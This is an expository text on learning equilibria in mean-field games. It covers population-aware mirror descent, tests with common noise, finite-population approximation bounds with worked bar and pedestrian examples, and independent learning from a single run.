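### Mirror descent with a mixed replay buffer

Wu and colleagues replace fictitious play with mirror descent. They call the method master online mirror descent and apply it to games with a final time step, so the network takes the time, the player's state and the histogram as inputs. One round works as follows:

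1. Simulate 500 players who use the current policy to estimate its flow from each training start.
2. Empty the replay buffer.
3. Let a player act against each of these flows in turn, over many episodes. Store every transition in the buffer, including the distributions before and after it, and train the network on random batches with the Munchausen target.
4. Take the softmax of the network's output, divided by $\tau$, as the next policy.

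The loop order in the third step is meant to prevent forgetting. The player faces every flow once before returning to the first, so the buffer contains transitions from all the starts, and a typical batch includes transitions from several. If she trained against one flow for thousands of episodes before moving on, the network could lose what it had learned about earlier flows.

The method does not need to store past policies because the Munchausen target already includes the previous policy, which contains the running sum of Q-functions. It does not need old transitions either, so it can empty the buffer. Master fictitious play, by contrast, adds a network in every round.

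However, the network now has to hold a separate sum for every possible distribution. A distribution that occurs in round 50 may never have occurred in rounds 1 to 49. In that case, the earlier Q-values in its sum are generalised from training on other distributions.

Population-dependent policies also make convergence harder to prove. The continuous-time proof for mirror descent tracks the probability of each action at a fixed time and state. With a population-dependent policy, these probabilities can also change because the population at that time differs from the one in the previous round, and the proof has no term for this effect. Wu and colleagues sketch how monotonicity might help in games with common noise, but they leave a convergence proof to future work.

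*Operator Learning for Families of Finite-State Mean-Field Games* (2026) instead trains a model to map a starting distribution and a final cost directly to the equilibrium value function, aiming for guarantees that cover starting distributions not seen in training. To obtain precise bounds on approximation and generalisation, it considers only final costs from a parametrised family.

### How well it generalises

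*Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which presents the 2024 version of the method, includes four games. The first three use 11 × 11 grids. People spread out through one room in the first and four connected rooms in the second, and they gather near a bar in the third. The fourth is a linear-quadratic game on a line of about 40 cells, in which people want to be near the crowd's average position. Each game lasts about 30 steps.

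Wu and colleagues trained on five starting distributions and tested on five others. The table shows exploitability on the test distributions after 200 rounds.

| Method | One room | Four rooms | Beach bar | Linear-quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play, no population input | 135.32 | 146.45 | 83.24 | 0 |
| Master fictitious play | 84.76 | 72.66 | 40.12 | 22.78 |
| Neural mirror descent (2022 version) | 175.91 | 166.84 | 80.81 | 0 |
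| Wu and colleagues' method, no population input | 163.42 | 159.67 | 61.71 | 0 |
| Master online mirror descent | 78.2 | 60.0 | 22.05 | 8.20 |

The population input matters more than the choice between fictitious play and mirror descent. In the first three games, adding it to the method of Wu and colleagues lowers exploitability by 52% to 64%. Exploitability is lower with master mirror descent than with master fictitious play, by 8% in one room, 17% in four rooms and 45% at the beach bar. The training curves average five runs, but the table gives no spread, so the 8% difference may not be meaningful.

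None of the policies is close to equilibrium in the first three games. When a crowd is evenly spread over 121 cells, the crowd term in the reward gives each player $\log 121 \approx 4.8$ per step, or about 144 over 30 steps. In one room, a player could gain more than half that by deviating from the best policy in the table. All the methods did worse on the test distributions than in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting and too few training distributions.

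Giving the policy the population histogram as an extra input can also make results worse, as it does in the linear-quadratic game. The methods without this input reach zero exploitability, while both master policies remain exploitable. The penalty for moving is small in this game, so everyone can meet at the same place wherever the population starts. The best policy therefore hardly depends on the population, and a network that receives the histogram has to learn to ignore it.

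Wu and colleagues show their training and test distributions as pictures but don't measure how far apart they are. In a separate test that took the policy further from its training, another group joined 500 people while they were spreading out. The crowd still ended up evenly spread with 200 newcomers, but not with 2,500. The newcomers may have had too little time left. The network had also trained only on crowds that start in one area and gradually spread out, never on one that suddenly becomes concentrated again.

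Another experiment used 30 starting distributions for training: ten concentrated at single points, ten bell-shaped and ten random. A network with two layers of 64 units, the size used for five starting distributions, had difficulty converging, so this experiment used layers of 256 units. Exploitability was computed exactly, and over five runs in each of the two spreading games it was lower for master mirror descent than for master fictitious play.

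They also varied the size of the replay buffer in the four-room game. With small buffers, the network forgot some of the starts and performed poorly. This is expected, because five starts of 30 steps each produce 150 transitions, and a buffer that holds only 30 would contain just the latest start. The experiment supports mixing the starts, but it does not test whether emptying the buffer in every round helps.

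Wu and colleagues compared the two master policies on small grids of several sizes. They considered maps above 25 × 25 uninformative, because players could not explore even half of such a map before the game ended. A 25 × 25 map has 625 cells. The building that was solved exactly had 800,000, but only one starting distribution.

### Common noise in neural methods

The 2025 version presents seven examples in three environments, including examples with two kinds of common noise. With the first kind, a bar on a beach of 11 cells may close halfway through the game. With the second, a current pushes everyone along a line of about 100 cells, first one way and later the other, and the initial direction is random. The network receives the full history of the noise, with zeros in place of future values so that the input always has the same length.

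Both master policies produced crowds that resembled the model-based solution. With the current, mirror descent and fictitious play converged equally fast. Both tests have only two possible noise histories, whereas the moving-point game that Perolat and colleagues solved exactly has 1,024. The network also receives the noise history, which determines the population for a fixed start and a given policy, so success in these tests does not show that the population input helps with common noise. The 2025 table of test exploitabilities repeats the 2024 figures, which involve no common noise.

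*Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) tests much more varied noise. Its beach-bar game has 20 cells in a circle and lasts 50 steps. At each step, the noise may move everyone in a cell together by up to five cells in either direction, independently of the other cells. This allows $11^{20}$, or almost $7\times10^{20}$, combinations of shifts in a single step, far too many to keep a separate table for each history.

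One method uses fictitious play with neural best responses that take the population as an input. It then combines the resulting policies into one by training another network to produce a population flow that matches their average flow under the same random shocks. A close match does not guarantee good actions, because equal numbers of people can swap places for no reason, which leaves the flow unchanged but lowers the reward of everyone who moves.

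Lambrecht and Laurière then treat this policy as an expert and train two networks to imitate it, one with the population as an input and one without. They repeat this for 25 parameter settings, with five runs each, and do the same for a game where people want to gather near one of two night clubs. The network with the population input imitated the expert better in every setting. The network without it learned roughly the expert's average action, but its disadvantage was less clear in the night-club game when a single imitator joined a crowd of experts.

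Reacting to the population can also amplify errors. A small mistake shifts the crowd, and everyone then reacts to the shifted crowd. If the imitator's action probabilities are off by at most $\delta$ on average at any step, the bound that Lambrecht and Laurière prove on exploitability contains the term

$$\delta\,(1+L_P+L_E)^H,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, and $L_P$ and $L_E$ limit how sharply the transitions and the policy react to the population. If $L_P + L_E = 0.1$, the factor after 50 steps is about 117. The theorem assumes that rewards vary at a bounded rate with the population, which is not true of either 20-cell game. There, the reward jumps when more than 10% of the crowd is at the bar or club.

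Wibault and colleagues tested the method of Wu and colleagues on games with common noise in which players have less information. In versions of the linear-quadratic and beach-bar games with 100 states each, players observe the crowd's average position, but not the full distribution or the time. Mirror descent did poorly in both games over ten runs, which Wibault and colleagues attribute to its lack of memory. Methods with memory learned to move people away from the bar just before it might close, which requires keeping track of time. These results do not contradict those of Wu and colleagues, whose network receives the time, the full distribution and the noise history.

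Mirror descent also lagged behind in an economic model with 1,000 states, where players choose how much of their wealth to spend. Missing information is a less likely explanation in this model, because players can infer most of what matters about the population from the interest rates and wages they observe. Wibault and colleagues suspect the large number of states and actions is the cause. A Q-network learns a separate value for each level of spending and makes little use of the fact that neighbouring levels have similar effects.

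## From infinite to finite populations

Real crowds are finite, so a policy computed for infinitely many players is useful only if each of finitely many players would gain little by deviating from it. Suppose $N$ people play the two-bar game and each goes to bar A with probability 0.7. Each person adds $1/N$ to the crowd at the bar she chooses. Her expected payoff is therefore $0.3 - 0.3/N$ at bar A and $0.3 - 0.7/N$ at bar B, so always going to A earns her $0.12/N$ more than the mean-field policy does.

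The share of people at each bar also varies by chance. This does not affect the expected rewards here, because they are linear in the share, so the good and bad evenings cancel out. But suppose a queue forms at bar A whenever more than 70% of the crowd is there, and lowers the reward by a further $2(p - 0.7)$. An infinite crowd never exceeds 70% at equilibrium, so the mean-field policy stays the same. A finite crowd exceeds 70% on about half of all evenings, so a player does better by always going to bar B.

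| Players | Gain from deviating, no queue | Gain from deviating, with a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.070 |
| 100 | 0.0012 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.000012 | 0.0026 |

With the queue, the gain shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, because the share at bar A typically differs from 70% by about $0.46/\sqrt N$. The standard approximation theorem gives the same rate.

### The approximation theorem

Write $J^N(\pi';\pi)$ for the expected total reward of one player who uses $\pi'$ while the other $N-1$ use $\pi$. The exploitability of $\pi$ in the finite game is

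$$\mathcal{E}_N(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J^N(\pi';\pi) - J^N(\pi;\pi).$$

Guo and Laurière prove that if $\hat\pi$ is a mean-field equilibrium, $\mathcal{E}_N(\hat\pi)$ goes to zero as $N$ grows. They assume that transitions do not depend on the crowd and that rewards are continuous in the population distribution, and they give no rate. Yardim and colleagues, whose hardness results concern the computation of equilibria, also prove a rate. They allow crowd-dependent transitions, as long as rewards and transitions are Lipschitz continuous. With $H$ time steps, their bound is

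$$\mathcal{E}_N(\hat\pi) \le \frac{C}{\sqrt N}, \qquad C \text{ of order } H^2\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}).$$

The number $L$ limits how much one time step can magnify a difference between two crowds that use the same policy. If $L < 1$, the sum stays bounded and $C$ grows like $H^2$. If $L = 1$, $C$ grows like $H^3$, and if $L > 1$ it grows exponentially.

The proof compares the finite crowd with the mean-field flow:

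1. Given where everyone is now, the players make their next moves independently. The share of players who land in any one state therefore differs from its expected value by at most about $1/(2\sqrt N)$ on average.
2. The difference from earlier steps carries over, multiplied by at most $L$. After $n$ steps, the total difference is at most of order $(1 + L + \dots + L^n)/\sqrt N$.
3. Since rewards and transitions change at a bounded rate with the crowd, a player's total reward in the finite game is close to her reward in the mean-field game. This holds whether she follows $\hat\pi$ or deviates, and her own effect on the crowd is only of order $1/N$.
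4. No deviation pays in the mean-field game, so the gain in the finite game cannot exceed the sum of the two errors in reward.

If the policy is only an approximate equilibrium, the bound also includes its mean-field exploitability, so a larger population does not make up for a badly trained policy. The published bound adds twice the exploitability, but adding it once is enough for the argument.

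The theorem considers only deviations to policies that depend on the time and the player's own state, and a player who sees more can gain more. In the two-bar game without a queue, a player who sees 99 others choose first can pick the bar that is less crowded than at equilibrium. She gains about 0.036 on average, thirty times as much as a player who cannot see the others, although this advantage also shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.

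The theorem also does not imply that every equilibrium of the finite game resembles a mean-field one. Guo and Laurière point to known counterexamples. For instance, players who can observe one another may cooperate because everyone would punish a defector. In the infinite game, a single defector leaves the distribution unchanged, so nobody can react to her.

A similar guarantee holds for the weaker equilibria that mirror descent reaches without monotonicity. Muller and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, when $N$ players follow a mean-field correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, the gain from deviating is again of order $1/\sqrt N$.

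### How many players the bound needs

Yardim and colleagues give explicit constants, which makes it possible to calculate when the bound becomes informative. Take a pedestrian model with 100 cells and 20 time steps in which the crowd does not affect movement, so that $L = 1$. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let it change by at most the total difference between two distributions. The main term of the bound is then

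$$100\,\sqrt{\tfrac{3.14}{2}}\times 2.5 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 20)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt N} \approx \frac{65{,}800}{\sqrt N}.$$

No player can earn more than 20 in this game, so the bound is uninformative until there are about 11 million pedestrians. It guarantees that no player can gain more than 1 by deviating only when there are over 4 billion.

Most of this comes from the generality of the proof. If the crowd does not affect movement, pedestrians who follow policies based on their own position move independently. Their distribution at any step is then a sample of $N$ independent positions, and errors from earlier steps do not accumulate. The average total error over 100 cells is at most $10/\sqrt N$. Counting this error once for the deviating player and once for a player who keeps the policy gives a bound of about $2 \times 20 \times 10/\sqrt N = 400/\sqrt N$.

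| Guaranteed limit on the gain | Players needed, general bound | Players needed, using independence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (no information) | $1.1\times10^7$ | 400 |
| 1 | $4.3\times10^9$ | 160,000 |
| 0.1 | $4.3\times10^{11}$ | $1.6\times10^7$ |

Even the sharper bound is for the worst case. Without a queue, the two-bar game shows that the true gain can shrink like $1/N$.

It is also easy to overestimate $L$. Yardim and colleagues bound it by $K_\mu + K_x/2 + K_a/2$, where the constants measure how much the distribution of a player's next state can change with the crowd, her current state and her action. In the pedestrian model, $K_\mu$ is 0, but the other two are both 2 because different cells or moves can lead to entirely different places. The formula then gives $L \le 2$ and a bound that doubles with every time step, although the true value of $L$ is 1.

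Many of the benchmark games fall outside both theorems because their logarithmic crowd penalty becomes arbitrarily steep as a cell empties. Suppose the mean-field equilibrium puts 0.1% of the crowd in some cell. The term $-\log\mu(x)$ then gives a player there 6.9. In a crowd of 100, she alone makes up 1%, so she can receive at most 4.6. The mean-field calculation overvalues the cell, but she goes there so rarely under the equilibrium policy that avoiding it would gain her little. The approximation may therefore still be good in these games.

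### When small differences grow

If the crowd affects transitions, the exponential growth can actually occur. Yardim and colleagues prove this with a game of six states and two actions. Players start on the left or the right with equal probability and choose action A or B. Each player then moves to the left or right at random, regardless of her action. If a share $x$ of the crowd was on the left, the probability of moving left is $\tfrac12 + 8(x - \tfrac12)$, cut off at 0 and 1. Each round takes two time steps.

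An infinite population splits exactly in half and stays that way, but a population of 10,000 typically starts about half a percentage point away from an even split, and each round multiplies the imbalance by eight. If 50.5% start on the left, the expected shares in the following rounds are about 54%, 82% and 100%. With a million players, a hundred times as many, the collapse onto one side takes only one more round. From a typical start of 50.05%, the expected shares are about 50.4%, 53.2%, 75.6% and 100%.

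The reward for action A is the share of the population on the player's own side, divided by the larger of the two shares. The reward for action B is the share on the other side, divided by the same larger share. At an even split both rewards are 1, and a small extra term makes the equilibrium policy choose each action with probability one half. After the collapse, when everybody is on the same side, A gives 1 and B gives 0. The mean-field policy then receives an average reward of one half per round, while a player who always chooses A receives 1.

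This difference accumulates for the rest of the game. Yardim and colleagues prove that the gain from deviating is of order $H$ unless the number of players is at least of order $2^H$. With 50 time steps, $2^H$ is about $10^{15}$. The finite game does have a simple solution that works well. If everyone always chooses A, hardly anyone can gain by deviating after the first few rounds. The mean-field analysis misses this solution because it assumes that the crowd stays balanced.

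Games whose transitions don't depend on the population avoid the problem, because a time step cannot magnify the difference between two population distributions. The convergence proofs for fictitious play and mirror descent in monotone games also assume such transitions. In the games they cover, if rewards are Lipschitz, the policy therefore also works in finite populations, with an error that shrinks at a reasonable rate as the population grows. In traffic and epidemic models, transitions depend on the population, so neither the convergence guarantee nor the finite-population guarantee applies.

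For stationary games, the bound is of order $1/\big((1-\gamma)^3\sqrt N\big)$ if the crowd's movement does not magnify differences. Yardim and colleagues construct games that violate this condition, with discount factors above about 0.71, in which the gain is at least of order $N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the exponent is about 0.15, so halving this lower bound takes 96 times as many players, compared with four times as many at the $1/\sqrt N$ rate.

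### Playing the policy with N players

One can test the approximation directly by letting $N$ players use the computed policy, finding the best deviation for one of them, and repeating this for several values of $N$. In their work on traffic routing, Cabannes and colleagues studied both the finite and mean-field games on two small networks that are standard examples in traffic research, the Pigou network with two parallel roads and the Braess network with a shortcut. They found the mean-field approximation generally very accurate once there were more than a few dozen vehicles. This is encouraging because traffic affects travel times, so the theorem's constant could grow exponentially with the horizon.

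The two networks are tiny, however, so their results are weak evidence about a city. The reported exploitability for the larger Sioux Falls network comes from the mean-field game. Measuring the additional error from having a finite number of drivers would require simulating 14,000 separate vehicles.

Such measurements need many repetitions when the gain is small. With 100 people and no queue, the reward at either bar varies by about 0.046 from one evening to the next, almost 40 times the gain from deviating. Without the formula, one would need around ten thousand simulated evenings to distinguish the gain from zero. In a game with many time steps, one would also have to train the deviating player.

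It is easier to simulate the players and look at the result. Magnino and colleagues do this with DEDA-FP, their version of neural fictitious play for continuous spaces. They plot 2,000 agents moving through four connected rooms, with arrows for their velocities, and present the plot as evidence of how well the mean-field approximation captures a large population. The agents spread out as intended, but the plot does not show whether one of them could get a higher reward by taking a different route. Agents could also spread out in much the same way while moving more than they should.

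Measuring incentives in this example would first require defining the finite game, because 2,000 separate points have no density. One would have to replace the density in the reward with, for instance, the number of agents within a certain radius. The gain from deviating would then depend on the radius as well as on $N$.

### Learning inside the finite population

Most of the learning methods so far need a program that can return the population distribution for any policy, or at least restart the population from a chosen distribution. That is impossible if the players are real drivers, and even a traffic simulator may not allow it. *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games* (Yardim, Cayci and colleagues, 2022) studies what $N$ players can learn in one run, without restarts or outside control of where the players are.

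They work with stationary games in which players receive a bonus $h$ for randomising. In the centralised version, everyone uses the same policy, and each round has two parts:

1. Everyone keeps the current policy while the algorithm estimates its Q-function from the experience of a single player. It waits several time steps between updates so that the population can settle and successive observations become almost independent.
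2. Everyone switches to the policy that solves

$$\pi^{k+1}(\cdot|x) = \arg\max_p\Big[\sum_a p(a)\,q^k(x,a) + h(p) - \frac{1}{2\eta}\sum_a\big(p(a) - \pi^k(a|x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $q^k$ is the estimated Q-function without the current step's bonus, and the maximum is over policies whose bonus is not too low.

This resembles regularised mirror descent, with a squared distance in place of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and likewise needs no full best response.

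Yardim and colleagues prove that the expected distance from the equilibrium policy falls to $\varepsilon + O(1/\sqrt N)$ after $1/\varepsilon^2$ time steps, up to constants and logarithms. They contrast this with an earlier method by Zaman and colleagues, which also learns from a single path but needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples. That method updates its population estimate more slowly than its policy, and it must still be able to set the population distribution at each step.

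In the independent version, each player learns only from her own states, actions and rewards. All players follow the same schedule, but their experiences differ, so their estimates and policies drift apart. In the mean-field equilibrium, all players use the same policy, so the proof requires longer evaluations to keep the drift small. This raises the number of time steps to about $1/\varepsilon^{2+a}$, where $a$ depends on the game and is zero if the game is smooth enough. Yardim and colleagues think the extra time steps may be an artifact of their proof. They describe the result as the first bound on the number of samples for independent learning in mean-field games.

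Both versions rest on restrictive assumptions. Every player must keep trying every action and be able to reach every state within a fixed time. The bonus for randomising must also be strong enough to make the policy update a contraction, and this bonus shifts the equilibrium. Yardim and colleagues leave open whether regularly changing the reference policy, as in the re-centring method for monotone games, could remove this bias.

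The strictest condition is that the population must settle under any policy, with $K_\mu + K_x/2 + K_a/2 < 1$. On a grid where players move only to neighbouring cells, two cells that are far apart have no possible next cell in common, so $K_x = 2$. The sum is then at least 1, whatever the values of $K_a$ for the actions and $K_\mu$ for the crowd. Adding random movement between neighbouring cells does not change this. The theorem therefore covers none of the usual grid games with rooms, mazes or buildings.

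Even where the theorem applies, the $1/\sqrt N$ term can be very large. Suppose a game has two states and $\gamma = 0.9$, and a player has at least a 25% chance of being in either state after one step and takes each action at least 25% of the time. Suppose also that the crowd affects only rewards, which change by at most the difference between two distributions, and that $K_x/2 + K_a/2 = 0.5$. With the constants in the appendix, the bound on the Q-function's error then includes a term of at least $10^6/\sqrt N$. Without the bonus, total rewards cannot exceed 10, so the bound is uninformative for fewer than about $10^{10}$ players. The method might work much better than the bound guarantees, but the main text contains no experiments showing how large a population can learn this way.

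In Benjamin and Abate's work, networked players copy their more successful neighbours. They can also estimate the distribution of the whole population from what they see nearby and what their neighbours tell them. Copying probably helps with the problem that, in theory, slows independent learning, because it keeps the players' policies from drifting apart.

Copying suits games that reward acting alike, but it could do harm in a congestion game. If some players always go to bar A and others always go to bar B, and everyone copies whoever earned more last time, everyone ends up at one bar and moves to the other the next evening, as in fixed-point iteration. Copying a policy that randomises correctly would avoid this, but one evening's reward is weak evidence of which policy that is.

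These experiments all use simulated players. The method of Brunnbauer and colleagues learns from recorded data, but that data also came from simulated agents, and Magnino and colleagues leave real-world applications to future work. Field data would test assumptions built into the simulations, such as that players make their random choices independently. For example, if 10,000 people go out in groups of ten and each group chooses a bar together, the share of people at each bar fluctuates as much as it would with 1,000 people choosing independently. In the game with a queue, the gain from deviating would then be about 0.008 instead of 0.0026.
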